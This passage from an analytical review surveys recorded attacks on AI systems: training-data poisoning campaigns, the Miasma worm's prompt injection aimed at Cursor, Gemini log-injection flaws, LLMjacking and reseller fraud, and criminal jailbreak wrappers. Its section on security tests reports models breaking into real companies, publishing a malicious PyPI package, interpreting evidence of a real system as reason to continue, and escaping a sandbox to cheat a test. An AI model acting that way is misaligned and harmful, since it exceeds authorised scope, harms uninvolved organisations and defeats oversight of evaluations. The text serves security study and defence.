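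Publicity can also make attacks seem more successful than they are. A company that sells AI security gains customers by announcing that it broke a famous model, so it has little reason to report a week of failed attempts. Claims made on launch day may also turn out to be exaggerated after most readers have stopped following the story.

Criminal use is even harder to date, because usually only the developer can see what people ask a hosted model, whereas anyone can search a public marketplace for malicious packages. Anthropic reviewed early use of Fable 5 and found no evidence that anyone had got around its safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous material. The review could find only misuse that Anthropic recognised, and the model was available for just three days before the suspension. If serious misuse happened on average once every ten days, there would be a 74% chance of none occurring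 in three days.

Comparing products under the same conditions would give better evidence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* does this for four leading models, but it doesn't compare each model's first week with later months. Researchers could run the same attacks on every new model, including those that receive little press, in its first week and again three months later. Operators of package libraries could count the malicious imitations of famous and obscure products before and after each launch. If attacks follow publicity, they should rise sharply when famous products launch but change little when equally vulnerable, obscure ones do.

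## Recorded attacks on training, testing and running systems

At least two groups have tried to corrupt the public web pages that AI developers train on. One wants to damage AI systems in general, the other spreads Russian propaganda, and neither seems to be after money.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain became public in January 2026. Its anonymous organisers ask website owners to feed faulty text and code to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training. The project's stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). The claim that its members work for major US AI companies comes from a single anonymous insider who spoke to The Register.

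A website owner who joins the project changes the site's settings so that crawlers receive pages from the project's server, which generates a new page for each request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 2,000 of these pages in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. About two thirds contained an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic.

Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain pages between January and June 2026. Ten contained code, and all ten passed a public set of filters for code data. The same filters passed 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code that the researchers collected directly and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. They check whether code is well formed, not whether it is correct. Three public filter sets for text passed 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the Poison Fountain text.

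The code result holds only if somebody first uploads the faulty code to a repository, because the dataset behind those filters takes code from repositories rather than web pages. At least one tool already automates the uploading.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so the only confirmed effect is that 14 pages are in a public archive. Experiments have planted backdoors with a few hundred documents, but those documents repeated the same trigger and response, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are all different. A few hundred of its pages would probably do very little. AI companies' crawlers may have collected many more, but the companies don't publish what they collect.

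Nepenthes, a tool built to waste crawlers' time by trapping them in an endless maze of generated pages, has got further into training data than Poison Fountain. Common Crawl stored 495 different pages from Nepenthes in the same six months, and Zhang and colleagues found one older page in FineWeb, a public training dataset. FineWeb's pages date from June 2025 or earlier, so it can't contain anything from Poison Fountain.

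The campaign also looks small. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum, and all the captured pages came from a site the developer runs. Data poisoning made up only 4.6% of the anti-AI actions that Zhang and colleagues found in communities devoted to arguing about AI.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It published 3.6 million articles in 2024. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. This motive is inferred, since nobody in the network has admitted to it.

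A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) passed on NewsGuard's explanation that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. In April 2025 the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about known Kremlin claims, repeating each one from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and two thirds of those came from Gemini. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of them used the site to support the claim.

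All 34 citations came in response to narrow questions about details that reliable outlets had not covered, and none appeared in the 96 answers to questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues found little evidence of manipulated training and conclude that the chatbots cite Pravda on topics with few good sources, known as "data voids". They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

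Their criticism is convincing, but their own study is small. Each question accounts for 32 of the answers, so a different choice of 13 questions could easily have changed the 5% figure. The chatbots could also search the web, so it is hard to tell what a model learned in training from what it had just looked up. Asking the same questions with search switched off would separate the two better.

A technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page about an invented hot-dog-eating contest, and leading chatbots repeated its claims within 24 hours. They almost certainly found the page through search, because developers don't retrain and release their models overnight. Under the definitions used here, this was an attack on a system in operation, although Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* presents it as poisoned training data.

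The data-void and manipulation explanations can both be true, because a propagandist can look for topics that nobody else covers and fill them. Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes in *Talking points* that earlier research had found signs of hostile states trying to do this.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers, as a precaution, removed domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data. Such a blocklist has limited reach. *SWARM* (2026) examined 2,183 documents that four search engines returned for queries about pro-Kremlin narratives, and found that judging documents by their outlet missed most of those that supported a narrative. Many were on mainstream sites that no blocklist includes.

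The most likely case of public text changing a commercial model was an accident. Banerjee, who works on AI policy, reports that xAI's Grok 4 lost its safeguards when given a short prompt containing the name of Pliny the Liberator, the hacker who claimed to have broken Fable 5. He attributes this to training on posts from X, where Pliny's jailbreaks are common. That is plausible, but he doesn't compare Grok 4 with a model trained without those posts. He found no good evidence that Pravda's articles had changed any model.

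### The Miasma worm

Attacks on the software around models have done much clearer damage. On 5 June 2026, a worm (a malicious program that spreads by itself) called Miasma reached Microsoft's repositories on GitHub. It is unrelated to an anti-crawler tool of the same name. NSFOCUS's *Miasma Worm Attacked Microsoft GitHub* attributes the worm to a group called TeamPCP.

The attackers had used a Microsoft contributor's credentials on 19 May to tamper with a Python package. Seventeen days later, they used the same contributor's credentials to add a few files to one of Microsoft's repositories, without changing its source code. Either nobody had replaced the credentials in that time or the attackers had stolen them again.

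The attack began when a developer opened the repository in a supported coding tool; downloading it was safe. Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Microsoft's editor VS Code can run set-up commands supplied by a project, and the added files used this feature to run the worm. The worm collected passwords and access keys for GitHub, cloud services and other systems, and used them to plant the same files in more repositories. It also threatened to wipe the developer's files if anyone cancelled a particular access token, which made cleaning up more dangerous.

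The attackers targeted Cursor by leaving a written instruction that told the assistant to run the program as part of setting up the project. This is prompt injection, and it was the only one of the four routes that depended on misleading a model. The other three relied on ordinary automation, and the one through VS Code needed no AI.

GitHub's automated systems disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within 105 seconds. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) describes all 73 as compromised. That number doesn't show how many developers opened an infected project or lost credentials, so it is a poor measure of the harm. Disabling the repositories also broke other companies' automated builds that depended on some of them. NSFOCUS puts the wider total at more than 473 affected packages and similar components in over 100 organisations.

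NSFOCUS doesn't give a motive. The most likely motive is money, since criminals can use stolen credentials for extortion or sell them, as the group Google tracks as UNC6780 does.

TeamPCP added coding assistants as a new way in to an attack method that already worked, much as the model of work-averse attackers predicts. Miasma descends from a worm that the group first used in September 2025 against npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, and a toolkit based on it became public in May 2026. The first two waves in June went through software packages, and only the third used coding assistants.

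### Security tests that reached real companies

Several AI models broke into real organisations in 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. In a typical test, called capture the flag, the model must break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing company, built the test environments for the cases in the table.

| Model | What it did | When the case became public |
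|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and user data from a real company and deleted records | 30 July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | 30 July 2026 |
| Anthropic research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 30 July 2026 |
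| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Exploited a flaw in another company's systems | 5 August 2026 |
| Google's Gemini | Got into three companies' websites in May 2026, partly by guessing passwords | September 2026 |

Anthropic told its models in prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and acknowledges that neither company had checked properly. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds for customers because they were meant to measure what the models could do.

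Small details of the exercises then led the models to real victims. The fictional company that Opus 4.7 had to attack shared its name with a real website. Mythos 5 found instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that security company's database.

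In July Anthropic described the cases mainly as operational failures. It was partly reassured that the research model had stopped by itself when it recognised that its target was real. But its later assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the model usually carried on with the attack when restarted from earlier points in the same run, so the good outcome may have been luck.

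The evidence on Mythos 5 was worse. Anthropic showed the result of each of the model's actions separately to fresh copies of it, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions. It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route only when Anthropic inserted a plain statement that the machine was on the public internet. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to the open connection and to two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly.

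In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. This rate is still high, and Anthropic is cautious about the result because the models' output, this time, correctly described the setting as a simulation.

No outsider attacked anything in these cases, but the tests exposed outsiders to harm. The affected companies had no part in the exercises and could not opt out. One supplier built test environments for three leading developers, so the same kind of mistake could affect all of them. The open connection may also have given the evaluation an attack surface that neither the developer nor the tester knew about. Anyone who controlled a page that the models visited could have tried to give instructions to an unreleased model without its usual safeguards, or watched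 how it attacked. There is no report that anyone did.

Closing the connection would not have prevented every incident. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were trying to cheat on a test. In another case, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access.

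### Misleading assistants in use

Most published prompt injections come from researchers, who report the flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), for example, describes three flaws in Google's Gemini assistants. One involved Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps customers manage their cloud systems and can read their logs. Logs record requests from strangers, so an attacker could put instructions in a request for the assistant to read later in the log. The other two affected Gemini's search personalisation and its browsing tool.

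Tenable showed that the three Gemini flaws, which Google has since fixed, could expose private data. The attacks required little or no deception of the user, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*. The confirmed effects are therefore the demonstration and the fixes, and the motive was research and the publicity it brings a security company. Miasma's instruction to Cursor is better evidence that criminals use prompt injection, although it doesn't show how often the instruction worked.

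Hackers can also ask a chatbot directly for access to an account. Global News reports that Meta's customer-support chatbot let hackers attach a new email address to somebody else's account, sent a verification code to that address and then offered to reset the password. They didn't need to hide instructions in a document, because the chatbot could change accounts and didn't properly check who was asking. A human support worker with the same powers and the same poor checks would have been open to the same fraud. Meta said it had fixed the problem and was securing the affected accounts.

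### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy part of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by sending the model a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. Developers call this distillation and use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Distilling another developer's model without permission is an attack on confidentiality.

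OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to collect answers from leading American models and train its own systems on them. An article reposted on longform.social, which cites Bloomberg's account of the memo, adds that Google had found what it believed were similar attempts in its logs. The alleged motive is commercial, because copying abilities costs less than developing them.

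This is an accusation by a competitor, and outsiders can't easily check it. Each question may look like normal use, and only the provider sees the pattern across accounts. Similar answers from the two models wouldn't prove deliberate copying, because chatbot answers are common on the web and a developer may collect them by accident. The number of suspicious questions also doesn't show how much the copied answers improved the new model.

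An attacker may save a jailbreak for later, but a competitor who wants to copy a model by collecting its answers should start soon after release and keep going, because the answers are most valuable while the model is ahead of the rest. Copying may be easier to catch than a one-time attack because it requires a lot of traffic.

### What the record misses

Publication dates are a poor guide to when the test incidents happened. Some took place in January, April and May 2026, but all became public between July and September. After OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July, Anthropic started searching its own records and found three incidents within two days. A count of news reports would show a sudden rise in late summer, much of it because companies had started looking for incidents.

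The first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic's search of about 141,000 test runs also missed the January case, because it left out a set of runs that turned out to have had internet access. A later search covered 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A Wall Street Journal report made Google's case public four months after the event, and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticised the company for keeping quiet.

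Incident databases can also overcount by listing the same incident twice. The OECD's monitor has two entries, both with AI-written summaries, that appear to describe the same Meta incident. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions unauthorised changes to the company's systems.

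Motives affect which attacks become known. Poison Fountain needs volunteers, so it advertises. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. A worm that spreads through public repositories is easy to notice. An intelligence agency that had planted a backdoor would tell nobody, and Banerjee argues that a victim who found it might keep quiet too. He compares such an attack to Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iranian centrifuges while the operators' instruments showed normal readings. Protest and politics may therefore look like the main motives for poisoning partly because protesters and propagandists are more likely to be noticed than other attackers.

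Banerjee also points out that a backdoor with an obscure trigger is harder to find but reaches fewer victims. Reported backdoors may therefore be the crude ones, with triggers common enough to turn up in testing. Searching the training data for strange text may not help much, because Graf and colleagues found that plainer poisoned text, without the labels that mark a chat, could still affect a model.

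Laws could make more accidents public. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) calls for federal testing standards and a duty to disclose problems in evaluations of leading models. Companies can only disclose what they have found, so undetected backdoors would still go unrecorded.

The lack of confirmed cases is still some evidence about how common such backdoors are. If each one independently had a 2% chance of being discovered and published, the chance that none had become public would be about 82% if there were ten, and about 5% if there were 150. The 2% is invented, and a skilled attacker would try to make it much lower, but under assumptions like these, the lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against widespread backdoors than against a handful.

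## Decoy servers and the market in stolen AI access

A honeypot for attacks on AI is an imitation AI service. Its owner puts it on the internet without advertising it and logs everyone who connects. The service has no real users, so every visitor is a scanner of some kind or an intruder.

### What a decoy records

Many people run language models on their own machines with a free program called Ollama. It asks for no password by default, so anyone who finds such a machine on the internet can use its models. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) cites a count of nearly 20,000 Ollama installations that anyone can reach, and describes a decoy the researchers built to look like one.

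The decoy runs no language model. It lists models it doesn't have, waits about as long as a real installation would, and sends a prepared reply. A more elaborate version also tracks each visitor's session and can repeat a word or do simple sums, because visitors often ask for these. Elzer and colleagues ran one copy of each version in a commercial cloud and one of each at a university, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

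| What the visitor did | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked which software or models were there | 230,841 | 79% |
| Sent input for a model to process | 56,063 | 19% |
| Tried to download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1% |

More than half of the inputs were arithmetic questions such as seven times eight, which test whether a real model is responding. Only 19 were prompts that safeguards are meant to stop, such as a request for a drug recipe. Some visitors attacked the server itself, trying to read stored cloud passwords or install cryptocurrency miners. Visitors also made 501 attempts to download models that had been altered to remove refusals.

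One of the odder findings is 172 instructions for the model to pretend to be one of two more capable models. Elzer and colleagues don't explain these. Somebody may have wanted to sell access to a weak model under a better model's name, which some resellers appear to do.

A decoy like this rarely records what the access is ultimately used for, because a thief who asks a harder question will see that the answers are useless and move on. A decoy with a real model might record customers' prompts, but a reseller normally forwards them from its own server, so the records would still not show who the customers are.

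The totals also depend heavily on a few machines. A typical address sent two or three requests to a decoy, but one sent 63,690, or 22% of all requests to the four decoys. Some visitors are not attackers, since researchers and search engines for connected devices, such as Shodan and Censys, routinely scan the whole internet.

### Two counts from the same winter

The security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of them in the eleven days from 28 December, or about 7,300 a day. All other addresses produced 10,934 over the whole period. GreyNoise thinks another campaign in its data, which peaked over Christmas, was probably the work of security researchers or bug hunters.

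The two busy addresses scanned for badly configured servers that would pass requests on to commercial models. They tried more than 70 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers, sending harmless questions such as how many states the United States has and how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a security newsletter, points out that the strawberry question helps to tell a leading model from a weaker one, and leading models are worth more to a thief.

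GreyNoise concludes that a professional attacker was building a list of targets. This is reasonable, since both addresses had a history of attempts to exploit other software flaws, more than 200 in all. But the decoys recorded only the search for targets, not any theft or sale.

Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, connect scanning for publicly reachable AI services to a shop that sells access to AI models. Their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 sessions on its own decoys in December 2025 and January 2026. In their account, machines tied to the shop test the services two to eight hours after the scanning, on average, by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and checking the quality of the answers. The shop then sells access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. Its owner promotes it on Discord and Telegram as "The Unified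 LLM API Gateway" and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

The first link is the weakest, because Cohen and Fogel leave open whether the shop runs its own scanners or uses the results of public ones. A decoy also can't show that a service that passed the test was later put up for sale. A test purchase that led back to a known victim would be much better evidence.

Cohen and Fogel give an average of 972 sessions a day. At that rate, 35,000 sessions would take 36 days, not the 40 usually given for the study, so they may have counted over a slightly shorter period. More importantly, the total doesn't measure the size of the resale business, because by late January 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to files, databases and other tools.

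The two companies may also have counted some of the same activity. One of GreyNoise's two addresses, the source of 30,514 sessions, belongs to a block of 256 addresses that Cohen and Fogel link to the shop. A hosting company can rent neighbouring addresses to unrelated customers, so this doesn't prove an overlap, but it is a good reason not to add the two totals or treat them as independent signs of a trend.

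Both companies sell protection against the attacks they describe. Pillar's article ends with a pitch for a product that finds exposed AI services, and GreyNoise gave its paying customers a fuller report. Elzer and colleagues sell no such product, and their decoys also recorded a lot of scanning and testing, so the vendors probably did not invent the basic activity. Their claims about who is behind it and how worried people should be deserve more caution.

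### From a stolen cloud account to a shop

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the term LLMjacking for the theft of model access. The first description, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), reported an attack that began with an old flaw in Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The attackers stole cloud credentials from the server and had a script that could check them against ten AI services. The script tested what each account could do, what its limits were and, where possible, whether the owner kept a record of prompts, all without sending the models any real questions.

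Brucato also found signs of a reverse proxy, a program that pools many accounts and lets customers use them without seeing the credentials. This was the main reason to think the attackers wanted to resell access.

In September 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that model requests rose tenfold during July and that the number of IP addresses involved doubled over the first half of the year. If the two figures are comparable, the average address was sending about five times as many requests, as one would expect from a few busy proxies. Most of the prompts were for role-play, according to CyberInsider, and many of the attacks came from countries under sanctions, such as Russia, where AI companies restrict access.

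*LLMjacking* (Morin, February 2026), a Sysdig article with the same main title as Brucato's, reports that attackers later began enabling models that account owners had never turned on, and that they targeted DeepSeek-V3 within days of its release. Morin concludes that the resale market Sysdig had predicted now exists. But the evidence for a named shop comes from Pillar's study, so Morin's article doesn't independently confirm it.

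Researchers took nearly 21 months, from Brucato's article to Pillar's, to publicly tie LLMjacking to a particular shop. That gap doesn't measure how long the market took to form. If Brucato was right about the proxy, people were preparing to sell access by May 2024.

### Who pays and who buys

The owner of the stolen account pays for everything. Brucato's worst case used Claude 2, which cost an average of $0.016 per 1,000 tokens. An account could process 500,000 tokens a minute in each of four regions, so the daily bill could reach

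500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080.

CyberInsider puts the later worst case above $100,000 a day. These figures are upper limits, and to reach the first, the thieves would have to use 2.88 billion tokens a day, around the clock, without the owner noticing.

If they did, and sold it all at half price, they would take in $23,040 a day and pay nothing for the model. Few sellers can have that many customers, but the example shows why the business is attractive even on a small scale. The seller's main cost is finding keys and replacing the ones that owners cancel.

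Many people who buy cheap access to AI models are ordinary users. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes "transfer stations", proxy services that sell access to models in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer access itself. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and companies. A common price is one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, and Qian puts the usual discount at 70% to 90%.

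Much of this supply breaks the developers' rules but doesn't come from hacked accounts. Operators register accounts in bulk to collect free credit, resell unused allowances or divide a $200 monthly subscription among several people. Some accounts are paid for with stolen credit cards, but Qian found no reliable way to estimate their share. Operators can also save customers' prompts and the model's answers and sell them as training data. Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling this data, though nobody has established how common the practice is.

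An investigation by Matt Lenhard found an even lower price. In the extracts that skybrian posted under the title *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard cites a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. He converts this to 13 cents on the dollar, but 425 divided by 3,333 is 0.13 yuan per dollar. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the price is roughly two cents. Willison (2026), writing under the same title, notes that this trade seems to be mostly Chinese and that some sellers also route requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots.

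| Seller | Price for $1 of official usage |
|---|---|
| The shop in Pillar's study | 40 to 60 cents |
| Chinese transfer stations | usually 10 to 30 cents |
| The package Lenhard cites | about 2 cents |

The shop that Pillar accuses of selling stolen access charges the most of the three. It may serve customers who can't easily use the Chinese services, but it can't charge much more than its competitors for long.

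Sellers of stolen AI access also compete with free tools. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn the free versions of chatbots and coding assistants into a service other programs can use. The projects draw on 64 AI services, most often DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. The researchers could check the terms of 62 services, and 58 of those forbid at least one of the practices involved. Developers created 93% of the projects in 2026, which suggests very fast growth, although older projects that stopped working may have disappeared before anyone could count them.

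Lenhard lists three reasons for buying from a reseller: getting low prices, gaining access from blocked countries, and using a model's answers to copy it. The ten busiest resellers he tracks receive 3.6 million visits a month in total, but not every visit leads to a purchase. Criminals have another reason to use resellers, because a developer who investigates a harmful request will find the reseller's account and address instead of theirs. If the developer bans the account, the reseller replaces it. This weakens account monitoring as a safeguard and makes it easier to keep trying jailbreaks, since an attacker doesn't have to open a new account after each ban.

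### What the customers get

A reseller can read and change everything that passes between the customer and the model. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 by asking them factual questions and comparing the answers with those from the official services. Seven of the ten cheap resellers gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but not firmly established. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model, seven had changed from normal to suspicious or the reverse.

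Different answers don't prove that a reseller swapped the model, because it may instead have added instructions, changed the settings or reused old answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the models directly. They found 17 resellers whose services had been used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases, the style of the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. For example, the "GPT-5" sold by two resellers looked like GLM-4, a much smaller open model. The method is fairly reliable, with 3% false alarms and 5% misses in a test on known models.

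Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Qian presents this gap as evidence of model swapping, but the style of the answers matched Gemini 2.5 Flash in all three cases. The study can't establish why the resellers' answers were so much less accurate.

Low prices per token can also be misleading because resellers report how many tokens each request used. Five of the 20 resellers Wu and colleagues studied reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At $5 per million tokens, for example, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to every question, however short. Wu and colleagues confirmed that one reseller charged for the extra tokens, but they couldn't tell whether it had added that much text to each request or only inflated the count.

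The worst outcome for a customer is an attack through the reseller. A dishonest reseller can insert a command into the answers it passes to a coding assistant, and the assistant may run it on the customer's computer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 such services, in which nine inserted malicious commands and 18 misused credentials that passed through them. Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 answers. The two findings are compatible, because if nine in 428 resellers insert commands, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. A dishonest reseller might also behave well until it sees a valuable target.

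Wu and colleagues studied only services with an English website that accepted cards or PayPal, so the worst sellers may be missing from their sample. None of these studies can show how much of the access on sale was stolen, because a customer sees only the reseller's side of the connection.

### New flaws as a source of keys

AI software is a good target for attackers seeking replacement keys, because programs that connect to several models often store the keys for all of them.

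On 17 March 2026, users of Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI agents, learned of a flaw that let anyone run code on an exposed server without logging in. Sysdig had set up decoys and saw the first attacks within 20 hours of the announcement, according to SecuriTricks' *CVE-2026-33017* (2026). The attackers had worked out from the public warning how to exploit the flaw. They used automated scanners and their own scripts to look for keys and credentials, which could also have given them access to connected databases, according to Plushcap's *CVE-2026-33017*. Sysdig didn't trace any keys to a reseller, so the link to the resale market is plausible but unproven.

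Twenty hours is fast but not unusual, and AI software seems to be following an existing pattern. SC Media cites the Zero Day Clock project, which found that by 2023, 44% of the flaws that attackers ever exploited were already being exploited within a day of disclosure.

Attackers hurry because they lose targets as servers install Langflow 1.9.0, which fixes the flaw. If half of the vulnerable servers were fixed within a month, the formula for saved jailbreaks would give an optimal wait of zero, even if the value of the remaining servers grew as fast as AI capabilities. A public flaw also attracts competitors, who may take the keys first.

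The 20-hour figure is the time until someone first attacked one of Sysdig's decoys. Attackers may have reached real servers sooner, and a decoy can't show how many real servers they broke into.

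## Underground forums and the timing of criminal products

Researchers read underground forums to learn what people in the criminal market are selling, asking for or complaining about, because decoy servers record only what intruders' machines do. Sellers advertise their tools on these forums, and buyers accuse them of fraud. The posts are dated, so they also help to show how soon criminals start selling products that use a new AI model after it appears.

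### How researchers study criminal forums

A typical study begins with a program that copies the posts on a forum. The researchers search the copies for words such as "ChatGPT", discard irrelevant results, read the rest and note what each discussion is about. This filtering removes most of the material. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) started with 12,707 discussions from the first seven months of 2025 and kept 163.

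AI models can help with the sorting, but they are not always reliable. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a model to label discussions by subject. About 80% of the discussions it marked as relevant were relevant, but its subject labels were almost always wrong. It also tended to select long debates about AI-assisted coding. Random samples turned up more common uses of AI that it had missed.

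To find out whether an advertised product works or even exists, researchers have to try to buy it.

Forums also give only a partial view of crime. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so they could not see private groups. Dupont and colleagues got their data from Flare Systems, a company that also collects posts from invitation-only forums and employs one of the three authors. Neither source is likely to reveal much about state groups, which have no reason to advertise. *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), a report by the security company ThreatDown, describes a June 2025 attack in which the Russian state group APT28 targeted the Ukrainian government with malware that got commands from an AI model and then ran them.

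Hughes and colleagues argue that if a tool worked well, other people would soon be selling guides, add-ons and support for it, and this trade would be visible on open forums even if the inventors kept quiet. The argument is good for tools that spread, but weaker for a tool that a gang builds for its own use.

### The first criminal chatbots

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) covers nine underground forums and markets from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to October 2023. Of 13,353 listings, only 25 offered a malicious AI service. They advertised 14 services, including WormGPT and FraudGPT, which promised to write material such as malicious code and phishing emails. The researchers also found 198 malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where people can publish chatbots. The bar for inclusion was low, since a chatbot counted if it gave a usable answer to a malicious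 request in at least one of three attempts.

The sellers had little technology of their own. Lin and colleagues identified eight existing language models behind the services and projects. Some products relied on jailbreaks of a mainstream model. Others used an *uncensored* model, meaning one that was never trained to refuse harmful requests or that stopped refusing them after someone modified it.

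The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services, two of them as free samples. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT, whose websites advertised automatic access by email after payment, but received nothing.

Two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments between 20 July and 12 September 2023. At most 84 customers therefore paid through those addresses, and the payments don't show that any of them got a working product.

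The AI services cost between $5 and $199, while one seller asked $399 for a conventional computer worm. Lin and colleagues conclude that the services are a cheaper way to get malicious code, but buyers still have to test the code a chatbot writes and put it to use, while the worm is a finished program.

By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they relied on, and two because their websites had shut down.

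### What the buyer gets

According to ThreatDown, most of what sellers offer as criminal AI in 2026 consists of wrappers, resold access and products that don't exist. It calls models that criminals trained themselves "vanishingly rare".

A wrapper adds a jailbreak to the customer's request and passes both to a mainstream model. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes KawaiiGPT, a free wrapper that uses commercial models such as DeepSeek and Gemini. Hughes and colleagues quote a farewell message from the self-described developers of a much-reported criminal chatbot, who admitted that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known jailbreak.

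Resold access is the trade in stolen and shared accounts described earlier. The buyer gets an ordinary model with its normal safeguards. In Hughes and colleagues' data, discussion of reselling OpenAI credit increased within months of ChatGPT's release, well before Sysdig described LLMjacking in 2024, though the credit was not necessarily stolen.

Sellers commonly defraud buyers in both trades. Since January 2026, Hughes and colleagues have seen a notable increase in sellers who offer access to Claude that they don't have. Other products exist but have misleading names. For example, Trend Micro reports that DevilGPT is mainly a collection of other people's AI tools.

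ReliaQuest points out that criminals rarely train their own models because it is expensive, difficult and unreliable. The clearest example in these studies of a model trained for hacking is WhiteRabbitNeo, which its developers made for penetration testing, or breaking into systems legally with their owners' permission. Forum users ask for free access to it too.

A product's name is a poor guide to its type, because nothing prevents a new seller from using a famous old name. WormGPT's closure was announced after the attention it received in 2023, yet it accounted for 26% of the product mentions in Dupont and colleagues' data from 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. In 2026 a website under the same name sells an "Ethical Hacking AI".

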